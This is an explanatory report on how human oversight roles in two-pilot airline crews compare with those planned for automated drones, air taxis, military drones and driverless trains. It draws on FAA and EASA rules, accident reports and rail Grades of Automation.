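# Human oversight roles in automated aircraft, drones, submersibles and trains, and how far the two-pilot model transfers

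## The two-pilot crew and the main oversight roles

Two qualified pilots fly a modern airliner, dividing the work and checking each other's actions. An autopilot does most of the steering on a typical flight, so both pilots spend much of their time monitoring it as well as each other. Drones, underwater vehicles, trains, ships and cars now steer themselves for long stretches too, while a person remains responsible. Some of their designers have used the airline crew as a model, sometimes with the automation as the second crew member. Whether that model fits depends on what the second pilot contributes.

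### Rank and task

In a two-pilot airline crew, the captain outranks the first officer and normally serves as pilot in command, the person responsible for the whole flight. At any moment in the flight, one of the two, regardless of rank, acts as pilot flying and controls the aircraft's path. The other acts as pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), non-binding guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

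In a sample operations manual on Code7700, a website for professional pilots, the pilot in command normally keeps that duty for an entire trip, however many flights it contains, while the flying and monitoring roles depend on who is controlling the aircraft at the time. The captain may fly the outbound leg while the first officer monitors, and the two may swap for the return or in mid-flight. When they swap in mid-flight, the FAA wants one pilot to assign the role aloud and the other to accept it aloud, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft.

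The combination of rank and role affects how the pilots check each other. When the captain flies, the first officer has to correct a superior's mistakes. When the first officer flies, the captain can overrule them, but a first officer who disagrees with the captain's plan still has to challenge a superior.

Airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The FAA promoted the term "pilot monitoring" in 2003 because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they were doing, according to the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the agency. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a group from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government, points out that the newer term makes monitoring sound like one person's job, when both pilots have to watch the flight path.

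### Smaller crews and two accidents

Long-range airliners of the mid-twentieth century could carry five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio removed the need for a separate radio operator. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how computers then replaced the navigator, and how computers and more reliable aircraft together replaced the flight engineer. The two remaining pilots took over the tasks the equipment did not do.

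Crews changed how they worked together in response to accidents. Early airline captains were used to working alone, and a larger crew did not by itself make them team leaders. As jet engines and better avionics reduced mechanical failures through the 1960s and 1970s, most of the remaining accidents involved crew performance. Two of them became standard teaching cases. Both aircraft still had a three-person flight crew, with the first officer flying.

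Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, approached Miami on the night of 29 December 1972. The green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, where the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer removed the light's lens and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain sent the second officer below the flight deck to inspect the gear, and an airline maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit later went down to help.

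The aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime signalled a departure of 250 feet from the selected altitude, but nobody commented on it. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were coming along. He did not mention the altitude, since brief false readings were common. Seconds before impact, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later. Everyone on the flight deck had worked on the light, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. A summary in the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* adds that the autopilot had disconnected inadvertently and that the crew had divided its duties badly.

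The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 failed in a different way, as the captain kept delaying the landing after the flight engineer warned him about fuel. On 28 December 1978 the DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with an unusual thump. The captain delayed the landing for about an hour to check the gear and let the flight attendants prepare the cabin. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reproduces much of what the crew said. The first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the flight engineer answered 5,000 pounds. When the captain mentioned another fifteen minutes, the engineer said this was "not enough" and would run them low. The captain went on planning the evacuation and later sent the engineer to look at the cabin. When the engineer returned, he reported about 3,000 pounds,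 "and that's it". The captain responded with an instruction about the fuel pumps after touchdown. When the first officer announced that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. The aircraft crashed six nautical miles from the airport, and ten people died.

The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's advisories. It listed a contributing factor: the other two crew members either did not grasp how critical the fuel state was or did not convey their concern to him. The FAA found in its own summary, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, that the crew had discussed the fuel needed for the approach very little, with one exception about 38 minutes into the hold. The two accounts are compatible, because the transcript contains several fuel figures but nobody used them to work out a latest landing time and insist on it.

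### Crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training and procedures that airlines developed to prevent such failures. It aims to make a crew use all its information, equipment and people. Shively and colleagues trace it to those accidents and to a study by H. P. Ruffell Smith, which linked how the captain led and communicated to how well the whole crew performed. Industry and government developed it in the 1980s as cockpit resource management. Many early courses borrowed from business-school seminars on personality and leadership style, and pilots did not like them much. Attitudes were hard to measure and even harder to apply in the cockpit. Over the next two decades, courses shifted their emphasis to behaviour that instructors can observe, and airlines now train and grade it in full flight simulators alongside technical skill.

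Four of its tools recur wherever engineers try to copy the airline crew. One is the briefing, in which the crew agrees on a plan before a flight or an approach and names what could go wrong with it. The monitoring pilot can then compare the aircraft's behaviour with the plan. Another is the call-out, a fixed phrase that a pilot speaks at a set point or on seeing a deviation, such as "1,000 to go" before levelling off.

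In verbalize-verify-monitor, a pilot states an intended action, the other pilot confirms that it fits the plan before it takes effect, and both then watch the result. Pilots use the method for changes to the autopilot and for taxiing at an unfamiliar airport, where the pilot who steers announces each turn well ahead.

Threat and error management is the reasoning behind the other tools. A crew tries first to avoid known threats, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, then to correct the errors it makes anyway, and finally to recover the aircraft if an error has put it in an unsafe state. Earlier generations of pilots were expected to be nearly perfect and suffered socially for admitting mistakes. Under the newer doctrine, every crew is expected to make errors, so a pilot can point one out with less embarrassment for either pilot.

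Shively and colleagues credit building teamwork in this way with part of aviation's safety record and propose extending CRM to automation. It is hard to tell from the record alone how large that part is, because engines, avionics and training devices also improved over the same decades.

### One altitude change

A routine climb involves most of the second pilot's tasks. Suppose an airliner is level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot engaged, and a controller clears it to climb to 13,000. The sequence below combines the Flight Safety Foundation guide's recommendations for altitude changes with its task list for heading changes, whose opening steps work the same way for altitude. Airlines differ in the details.

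1. Both pilots hear the clearance. The pilot monitoring reads it back to the controller, who can correct a mistake, and the two pilots confirm to each other that they understood the same number.
2. The pilot flying sets 13,000 in the altitude window. Both point at the window and confirm the figure, because people who perform a familiar check often look without taking anything in.
3. The pilot flying selects a climb mode, points to the display that shows what the autopilot is doing, and reads it aloud with the altitudes: "Out of 10,000 for 13,000", followed by the name of the mode. The pilot monitoring checks the same display. A correct altitude with the wrong mode can still send the aircraft somewhere unexpected.
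4. Both watch the climb. The pilot monitoring takes the radio calls and any other essential task, so that the pilot flying can stay with the flight path.
5. At 12,000 feet the pilot flying calls "1,000 to go" and names the mode that should come next. The pilot monitoring answers with the altitude on the instruments. Neither does anything unrelated until the aircraft is level.
6. The autopilot captures 13,000 feet, the pilot flying calls out the new mode, and both confirm that the climb has stopped.

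When the autopilot is off, the pilot flying has both hands busy, so the pilot monitoring turns the knobs. Each pilot then checks the other, since the pilot flying has to catch any wrong setting the pilot monitoring makes.

If the aircraft climbs past 13,000 feet, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation and expects to hear "correcting". The FAA recommends that airlines write down in advance when the pilot monitoring should stop calling and take control. One suggested trigger is two unanswered challenges. In the FAA's example of an approach to land, the pilot monitoring then announces "I have control, going around" and flies the aircraft away from the runway.

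Crews do not always cross-check as written procedures require. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, found that late or missing call-outs were the most common monitoring deviation. Of 211 such cases, 137 concerned the "1,000 to go" call, which pilots omitted or made only after an automatic chime prompted them. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group estimated that crews miss that call about a third of the time. Written procedures are therefore a poor measure of how much checking crews do.

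### Five jobs of the second pilot

The altitude change and the two accidents illustrate five distinct jobs in a two-pilot crew: sharing workload, catching errors, challenging decisions, noticing incapacitation and taking over. A machine or a person in a control room might do some of these jobs well and barely do others, so each job needs to be tested separately.

When two pilots share the workload, one has to keep attending to the flight path while the other deals with any problem. An incident report in the Flight Safety Foundation guide describes how a small problem distracted both pilots. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, to look in the manual for a way to fix a lavatory water leak. Both became absorbed in this, and the airliner missed a 60-degree turn and went 15 to 20 nautical miles off course.

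Pilots catch errors by comparing what somebody did with what the crew meant to do. The pilot flying states the intention beforehand so that the second pilot can make this comparison. In observations of airline flights that the Foundation cites, crews rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. This is a correlation, and a generally weak crew may be bad at both monitoring and managing errors. The FAA adds that people struggle to watch continuously for deviations that rarely occur and often do not realise that their monitoring has slipped, which is a problem for every machine a person supervises.

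A pilot can carry out a wrong decision without any handling error, as the captain of United 173 did when he extended the hold. To challenge such a decision, the second pilot needs an independent view of the situation and enough standing to be heard. Training provides some of that standing by teaching pilots what to say. In 1995 the researcher R. O. Besco proposed that a pilot escalate from a probing question to an alert, then to an explicit challenge and finally to an emergency warning. The flight engineer on United 173 got roughly as far as the alert.

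Incapacitation is sometimes obvious, as when a pilot collapses. Subtle incapacitation is harder to detect because the pilot may still be sitting upright with eyes open. Routine call-outs help because failure to give the expected answer can be a sign of incapacitation even when the aircraft is still on course. The FAA therefore lists subtle incapacitation alongside unanswered challenges as a reason for the other pilot to consider taking over.

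Taking over requires the most preparation of the five jobs. The second pilot has to be qualified, within reach of working controls and already aware of what the aircraft is doing. Both pilots also have to know who is flying after the exchange, which is why they use a fixed phrase. Someone who could do the other four jobs from a screen might still be unable to take over.

### Oversight roles when a machine does the steering

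In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors a machine that handles the moment-to-moment control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), is an influential treatment of the subject. It includes a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without human input. Nobody can continuously steer a distant underwater vehicle without a cable, because radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and arrives late. The supervisor of an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which has no cable, therefore gives it a survey route and checks its occasional position reports.

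An airline pilot using the autopilot is a supervisor in the same sense, although the FAA asks the pilot flying to stay as engaged as if flying by hand. The airline cockpit therefore already has two people and a machine. A design that pairs one person with automation removes a human supervisor, whatever the designer calls the machine.

A handover transfers control between automation and a person, or between two people. *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (Roelen, 2023), a study for the European Union's aviation regulator, describes a handover under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), a proposal to leave one airline pilot at the controls in cruise while the other rests. The resting pilot wakes and waits for the grogginess to pass. The pilot at the controls then explains the state of the aircraft and what has happened, and the two agree on who will do what. In an urgent handover, they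 may have to shorten or skip these steps. A handover can also happen without anyone noticing, as on Eastern 401, when the autopilot stopped holding the altitude and nobody took over the task.

A remote operator is a person who can drive or fly a vehicle from elsewhere, such as a pilot who steers a military or survey drone from a ground station by radio link. The operator may be able to take over, but only while the link works and with whatever delay it adds.

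In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives advice or permission, and the vehicle's own system controls its motion. Shively and colleagues mention self-driving cars that have to "phone home" when they meet a person directing traffic. A remote assistant might tell such a car that it may pass, but would have no steering wheel or brake. Companies and journalists often use "remote operator" for both kinds of work, so the term doesn't show whether anyone outside the vehicle could stop a collision.

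The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles that one person oversees at once. An airliner has two pilots for one aircraft, while a single controller might oversee ten driverless metro trains. If two of those trains stop in tunnels at the same time, the passengers on one of them have to wait for the controller's attention.

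## What the rules assign to people in airliners and drones

Aviation rules set the size of a crew, the person in charge and other people's duties. They are good evidence of the roles regulators intend, but they are not evidence that people can fill those roles. Airline crews, for example, sometimes omit or delay call-outs that their written procedures require, and a regulator could let one person watch twenty drones without knowing how many a person can watch. The documents also differ in legal force, since airline crew sizes are binding law while several of the drone and air-taxi roles come from a proposed rule or from company plans.

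### Crew size in Europe

In the European Union, a commercial passenger aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats needs two pilots, and so does every turbojet, however small. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, both must be on duty at the controls. For flights at night or under instrument flight rules, which allow pilots to fly in cloud, EASA gives one exception, which lets a single pilot fly a turboprop with nine or fewer passenger seats.

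European and US rules both let an airline pilot leave the seat briefly, for example to use the toilet, as long as another qualified pilot stays at the controls. So airliners already fly with one pilot at the controls for a few minutes at a time. The eMCO proposal would extend those minutes to a rest period for one pilot during cruise.

EASA's rulemaking task on eMCO lists what would have to make up for the resting pilot. The cockpit would need to reduce workload and help the remaining pilot make decisions. The airline would have to manage fatigue and security threats, and the aircraft would need some way to cope if the remaining pilot became incapacitated. EASA's condition is that eMCO be at least as safe as flying with today's crews, but its later research on single-pilot cruise cast doubt on whether eMCO could meet it.

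Most of the second pilot's five jobs have a counterpart on that list. The counterpart for challenging a decision is the weakest, because a decision aid can display a better option but nobody else would be awake at the controls to argue for it.

### Crew size in the United States

US law deals with crew size twice, once when the FAA certifies an aircraft and again when a company operates it. To get a large transport aeroplane certified, the manufacturer must show that its minimum crew can handle the workload. The certification rules list the tasks to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. The assessment must also consider the incapacitation of one pilot wherever the operating rules require two.

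The operating rules for airlines, in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, require at least two pilots. The airline has to designate one as pilot in command and another as second in command. Even if a manufacturer automated enough work to certify an airliner for one pilot, no US airline could fly it with one pilot unless the rule changed.

Part 135 covers charter and commuter flights in smaller aircraft. It requires a second in command in any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. An aircraft with fewer seats normally needs one as well when it carries passengers under instrument flight rules, but the FAA can authorise the company to use an approved autopilot instead. The autopilot must be able to control the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw.

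In this narrow case, US law already allows a machine to replace the second pilot, but the machine does only part of that pilot's work. It holds the heading and altitude while the pilot talks on the radio or studies a chart. It cannot question a decision to continue into bad weather, and if the pilot passes out, a basic autopilot will keep flying the last settings until the fuel runs out. The exception is evidence that regulators accept these gaps in small aircraft, where fewer people are at risk.

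With either crew size, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The airline has its own legal duties, including training its crews and maintaining its aircraft. The FAA can act against a pilot's certificate and penalise the airline, so the airline remains responsible even though one person is in command.

### EASA's levels of artificial intelligence

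A cockpit system that did more than an autopilot might take on more of the second pilot's work. The second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts such systems by how much they leave to the person, using three levels with two sublevels each. A level describes one system's function, so a single cockpit could contain functions at several levels.

| Level | What the system does | What it leaves to the person |
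|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Gathers and analyses information | Every decision and action |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports a decision, for example by suggesting options | The choice, and full authority over what follows |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Carries out tasks automatically under the person's direction | Direction and oversight, with full authority |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes decisions and acts on them under supervision | Supervision and the power to override, with partial authority |
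| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when necessary | Limited authority, mainly after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | No part in the operation |

Suppose a passenger falls ill and the crew has to divert. A Level 1A system might gather the weather and runway lengths at nearby airports, and a Level 1B system might rank those airports. At Level 2A, the pilot picks one and the system sets up the route. At Level 2B, the pilot and the system work out the diversion together and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. A Level 3A system could begin the diversion itself and alert the pilot if it reached its limits.

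EASA distinguishes cooperation from collaboration by what the person and the system must share. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach their own goal, follows a fixed division of tasks and reports what it is doing. This does not require a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and they communicate constantly. EASA's design aims for collaborative systems include asking the person to cross-check a decision and proposing a better strategy, with reasons, when the current one is poor.

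Collaboration therefore comes closest to the two-pilot model, at least as written. The biggest remaining difference is supervision. Two pilots check each other, and either can fly the aircraft if the other fails. At Level 2B, the person supervises a system that can make decisions, and is still the one who must notice when it is wrong. A design could meet the aims for communication and still leave the person with a difficult monitoring job.

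The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves advanced automation for later. It is not binding, but EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Regulators disagree about the word "teaming" because the FAA objects to personifying AI.

### The remote pilot under Part 107

Part 107, which the FAA introduced in 2016, governs most commercial flights in the US by small drones, those weighing less than 55 pounds. It makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for each flight, with final authority over it. The remote pilot must hold an FAA certificate. Someone without a certificate may work the controls, but only if the remote pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately. The remote pilot may also use a visual observer, who watches the drone and the surrounding sky.

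A Part 107 operation can therefore look a little like a two-pilot crew, with one person flying and another monitoring. But the rule does not require the second person, an observer who needs no pilot's qualification. Normally, the crew must keep the drone in sight, and each person may fly or observe only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive both limits.

Holding individuals responsible became awkward once companies wanted to run drone fleets. According to the trade publication DRONELIFE, the individual was responsible even when flying for a company. A waiver for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, which made that person liable for those operations.

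### The supervisor and coordinator under Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for drones flying beyond visual line of sight. The drones would do work such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land. They could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, and would fly at or below 400 feet.

The FAA's Part 108 proposal has no remote pilot in command. The FAA reasons, in a passage of the preamble quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because a drone has no responsible person on board who could take control. The agency takes the same view of aviation more widely, and its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) lists as one aim of automation to "reduce reliance on individual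 decisions and actions". The two-pilot model also reduces reliance on any one individual, but by adding another qualified person.

Two new roles, neither requiring a pilot's certificate, would divide the remote pilot's duties. The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. The flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary to keep conditions safe.

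The supervisor would have a captain's kind of authority, but over many aircraft. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the drone training company Pilot Institute, quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft" and notes that the supervisor does not engage with the aircraft directly. An airline captain sees the instruments and hears the first officer's warnings, while a supervisor might learn of a bad decision only after the drone has landed. "Final authority" here therefore means control over procedures and staffing more than command of a flight.

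Legal responsibility would also shift from the individual remote pilot to the organisation and its managers, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a white paper by an aviation lawyer and pilot. This makes sense if most failures come from software, maintenance or understaffing, which a coordinator cannot fix during a shift. The change also means the person watching the screen would have less formal authority than a Part 107 pilot watching a single small drone.

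According to Pilot Institute, the proposal would require coordinators to have five hours' experience with the particular make and model, overseen by a qualified coordinator or supervisor, and five more hours every 12 months to stay current. They could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten continuous hours of rest in every 24. The Transportation Security Administration could check their immigration status, criminal record and any presence on a watchlist, but their employer would judge their competence.

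Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every operation would have a coordinator. NAAA, the trade association for crop-spraying pilots, reads it as requiring all operators to have both a supervisor and a coordinator, whether they hold a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for higher-risk work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* describes companies appointing coordinators "as needed". The FAA's fact sheet lists both positions as requirements but mentions only certificate holders. This matters because the supervisor's job does not include watching individual flights.

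### What a coordinator could do in an emergency

To "intervene" could mean steering a drone around an obstacle, telling it to return to base, or pressing a button that makes it land. Under the proposal, drones would have simplified controls and keep themselves stable in normal and abnormal conditions. The coordinator would mostly choose among commands the manufacturer had provided.

Drone operators and industry groups objected to this in their comments to the FAA. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they argued that the design effectively rules out direct control by a pilot and so removes human intervention as a safety backstop. They also warned that it would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. They had a commercial interest in keeping their current methods, but their point about the backstop holds up in some failures, because a command to return to base is useful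 only if the drone can still determine its position and navigate.

Manual control could also make an emergency worse, for example if a coordinator with five hours' experience, who had been watching several drones over a radio link, tried to steer one of them. Whether manual control adds safety depends on the person's practice, the quality of the link and the type of failure. Designers who remove it have to show that the automation can handle the failures a pilot would have caught.

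### No fixed number of drones per person

Section 108.210(b) of the proposed Part 108 would bar a company from giving a coordinator more drones than that person can safely handle, but it would not set a numerical limit. Nilsson explains that the restriction applies in emergencies as well as in normal conditions. According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would state a ratio of drones to coordinators in their operating instructions. The FAA says it would individually evaluate plans to fly several drones.

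The emergency condition could be the stricter one. A coordinator might comfortably watch ten delivery drones on a calm day, but might have to check ten landing sites within a few minutes if a sudden storm forced them all to land. A safe ratio therefore depends on how many drones are likely to need help at once and how long each can wait.

The proposal sets fixed limits on fleet size, but not on how many aircraft each coordinator may supervise. Pilot Institute lists a maximum of 100 aircraft for a package-delivery permit, 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for agriculture. A company with 100 delivery drones could divide them among many coordinators or few, as long as it met the safety standard. Certificates would often remove the fleet limit.

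Researchers have not yet found a ratio of drones to operators that suits every operation. DRONELIFE (2026) describes a NASA-funded project on multi-drone operations, led by the research company Aptima. The project's principal investigator, Samantha Emerson, said the ideal ratio was "more complex than simply the number of unmanned aircraft to be managed". A general safety standard allows for that complexity, but it also leaves inspectors without an agreed test for judging a proposed ratio and gives manufacturers a commercial reason to favour a high one.

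Part 108 was still a proposal on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and that the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. The FAA had reopened public comments in January, but only on right-of-way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other. More than half of the original comments had concerned right-of-way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The narrow reopening suggests no change to the supervisor or coordinator roles, though the final text could still alter them.

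### Military drones and their crews

Large military drones have kept a crew of two per aircraft. The US Air Force flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone with about the wingspan of a small airliner, from a ground station with a pilot and a sensor operator. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator aims the cameras and helps guide the weapons.

The Reaper's pilot and sensor operator divide the workload much as an airline crew does, and the sensor operator can question what the pilot is doing. But the sensor operator is not a qualified pilot, so if the pilot became incapacitated, another pilot would have to take the seat.

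Reaper missions have also traditionally involved two crews in different places. A crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing by direct radio link, which avoids the delay of a satellite connection. A crew in the United States takes over by satellite for the mission and later hands the aircraft back. Such a flight includes at least two handovers between people who are not in the same room, and a long mission adds shift changes.

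The Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that would fly with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot would assign a task, such as searching an area, and software would fly the drone. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a figure of 1,000 drones, based on two for each of 500 fighters, to help the service plan its budget. The two-to-one ratio was not a tested limit on how many drones a pilot can supervise.

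This pilot would have a harder supervisory job in one respect than a drone coordinator on the ground, because the pilot must also fly a fighter. A single-seat aircraft such as the F-35 has no second pilot in the monitoring role to take over the radio or watch the flight path while the pilot deals with a drone.

A 2023 US Defense Department directive also requires autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander may exercise that judgment before takeoff by setting the targets and the area, so the directive alone does not show that the fighter pilot could stop an attack already under way.

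### Supervisors for pilotless air taxis

DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the proposed Part 108 would not cover air taxis, because it would not allow drones to carry people. A company that wants to carry passengers without a pilot on board needs another legal basis, so its plans for the person on the ground are proposals to regulators and customers.

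Developers increasingly call that person a "vehicle supervisor", according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The supervisor would follow several aircraft from a ground station, using radar, satellite positions and data sent from each aircraft. Supporters expect this to save money, because one salary would cover several flights. The magazine cites NASA research suggesting that there is a limit to how many aircraft one person can monitor.

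Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi on this model. When it presented the aircraft in October 2022, it said "multi-vehicle supervisors" would oversee every flight and could take control if needed. Taking control could mean steering the aircraft, which would require a pilot's skills and a fast, reliable link. It could also mean only sending the aircraft to a different landing site, which would require less skill and a less capable link but would be little use if the aircraft could no longer fly itself.

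The supervisor would also lack some cues that pilots on board have, such as vibration, smoke or an unusual noise. A passenger might notice one of these first and have to report it to someone responsible for several flights.

The table compares the intended roles. Its last column covers responsibility for the operation, which is separate from a manufacturer's liability for a defective aircraft.

| Operation | Who commands | Who watches | Who can intervene | Who answers in law |
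|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, two pilots | Captain, normally as pilot in command | Both pilots, with one assigned as pilot monitoring | Either pilot, at the controls | Pilot in command and airline |
| Small US charter aircraft with an autopilot in place of the second pilot | The only pilot | The same pilot | The same pilot | Pilot and charter company |
| Small drone, Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Remote pilot, sometimes with a visual observer | Remote pilot | Remote pilot in command |
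| Drone fleet, proposed Part 108 | Operations supervisor, as final authority over the fleet | Flight coordinator | Flight coordinator, mostly through high-level commands | Operating company and its operations supervisor |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Pilot in the ground station | Pilot and sensor operator | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot and military chain of command |
| Fighter with uncrewed aircraft (in development) | Fighter pilot, under a mission commander | Fighter pilot, while also flying | Fighter pilot, within the drone's commands and link | Military chain of command, including the pilot |
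| Pilotless air taxi (company concept) | Ground supervisor, in a role regulators have yet to define | Ground supervisor, across several aircraft | Ground supervisor, to an extent that depends on the design | Not yet settled |

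## What the rules assign to people on trains, underwater vehicles, ships and cars

Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, while airliners still fly with two pilots. One reason is that a train can usually stop where it is and wait for help, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. The jobs that designers give people on underwater vehicles, ships and cars also depend on how quickly the vehicle can reach a safe state, and on how well anyone outside can communicate with it.

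Binding law defines fewer of these jobs than it does in aviation. Technical standards set the grades for automated trains and the levels for automated cars, but they only classify vehicles and do not license anyone to operate them. The first international code for autonomous ships is voluntary, and a binding version is planned for 2032.

### The four Grades of Automation

Rail engineers sort automated trains by Grade of Automation (GoA), from GoA1, where a driver does nearly everything, to GoA4, where a train can run with no staff on board. In a paper published by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) explains that the grades cover four functions: safe movement, speed control, doors and dealing with disruption. At each higher grade, machines do more of that work.

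| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Driver | Automation, often after the driver presses a button | Automation | Automation |
| Controlling speed and stopping | Driver | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Closing the doors | Driver or guard | Usually the driver | Train attendant | Automation |
| Watching for obstacles | Driver | Driver | Barriers or sensors | Barriers or sensors |
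| Dealing with disruption | Driver | Driver | Train attendant, with help from a control room | Control room, and technicians who travel to the train |

At GoA2, the driver closes the doors at a station and often presses a start button. The automation then accelerates the train, holds its speed and brakes for the next platform. The driver watches the instruments and the track, and drives if the automation fails. At GoA3, the cab is empty, and an attendant elsewhere on the train checks that the doors have closed. Because nobody watches the track ahead, the railway has to keep people and objects off it or detect them automatically. Many metros can keep the track clear with tunnels, fences and platform doors, but this is harder on a main line, which has level crossings, fallen trees and animals.

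The GoA2 driver does much the same job as an airline's pilot monitoring, but without a colleague. In *Automation in Railway*, Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024) describe eye-tracking studies of drivers using the European Train Control System (ETCS), which displays instructions in the cab instead of on trackside signals. The drivers watched the display almost continuously and only glanced at the track. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that pure monitoring leads to monotony and fatigue, and recommend alternating it with periods of manual driving.

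A train driver who sees an obstacle on the track often cannot stop in time. A train's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its rate of braking. At 160 km/h, with fairly strong braking of one metre per second squared, it is about a kilometre. If the driver saw a fallen tree 400 metres ahead and braked instantly, the train would still hit it at more than 120 km/h. Because drivers cannot keep trains apart by sight at speed, railways rely on signalling to do it. This made it easier to remove the driver from the cab than it would have been on a vehicle that depends on someone looking ahead.

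### Train protection as an independent check

On an automated train, automatic train operation (ATO) does the driving, while automatic train protection (ATP) enforces limits whether a person or ATO is driving. ATP is present even at GoA1, where a person drives.

In ETCS, the protection works roughly as follows:

1. The signalling system tells the train how far it may go and how fast it may travel on each stretch.
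2. A computer on the train uses its braking performance to work out the highest safe speed at every point before that limit.
3. The driver or the ATO controls the train below that speed.
4. If the train goes too fast, the ATP gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

Automatic train protection (ATP) resembles the second pilot in that it catches errors. But it monitors continuously and does not depend on the driver's response, so it is probably better than a person at catching excess speed and missed stop signals. It can also check the automatic train operation (ATO) system, so a fault in ATO's speed control need not cause an accident. Engineers build ATP to a stricter safety standard than ATO for this reason.

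ATP checks the train only against the limits it has received. It cannot detect a car stuck on a level crossing or a controller's poor decision about where to hold a train full of passengers. If somebody has entered the wrong speed limit for a section of track, ATP will enforce it. ATP does one of the second pilot's jobs very reliably, but not the job of challenging decisions.

Brandenburger expects suppliers' systems to outperform human drivers in routine operation as long as ETCS is fully available. He compares this to the first 70 or 80 per cent of a project, after which progress becomes slow and expensive. The harder cases that remain include missing ATP, uncertain train position, faults that are difficult to diagnose, and sports fans forcing doors open. The percentages are an analogy and don't measure how much rail work machines can do. But his list points to a difficulty with using people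 as the fallback, because they may have to take over when the independent check is also unavailable. On many railways, staff then drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

### Attendants, remote train operators and traffic controllers

Three people can be involved when an automated train stops unexpectedly. A traffic controller manages train movements in an area and decides which train goes first, as an air traffic controller does with aircraft. A remote train operator can drive an individual train from a control room. A train attendant, present at GoA3 but not at GoA4, can walk through the train, look at a damaged door and talk to passengers.

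Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe a prototype control room in which the remote operator is responsible for all the trains in an area and works beside the traffic controllers. A large wall display shows them all the same information. If an automated train stops because there are animals on the line, the remote operator receives a request to take over and assesses the situation using live video from the front of the train. The operator then drives the train clear with a lever for power and braking, and returns it to automatic control.

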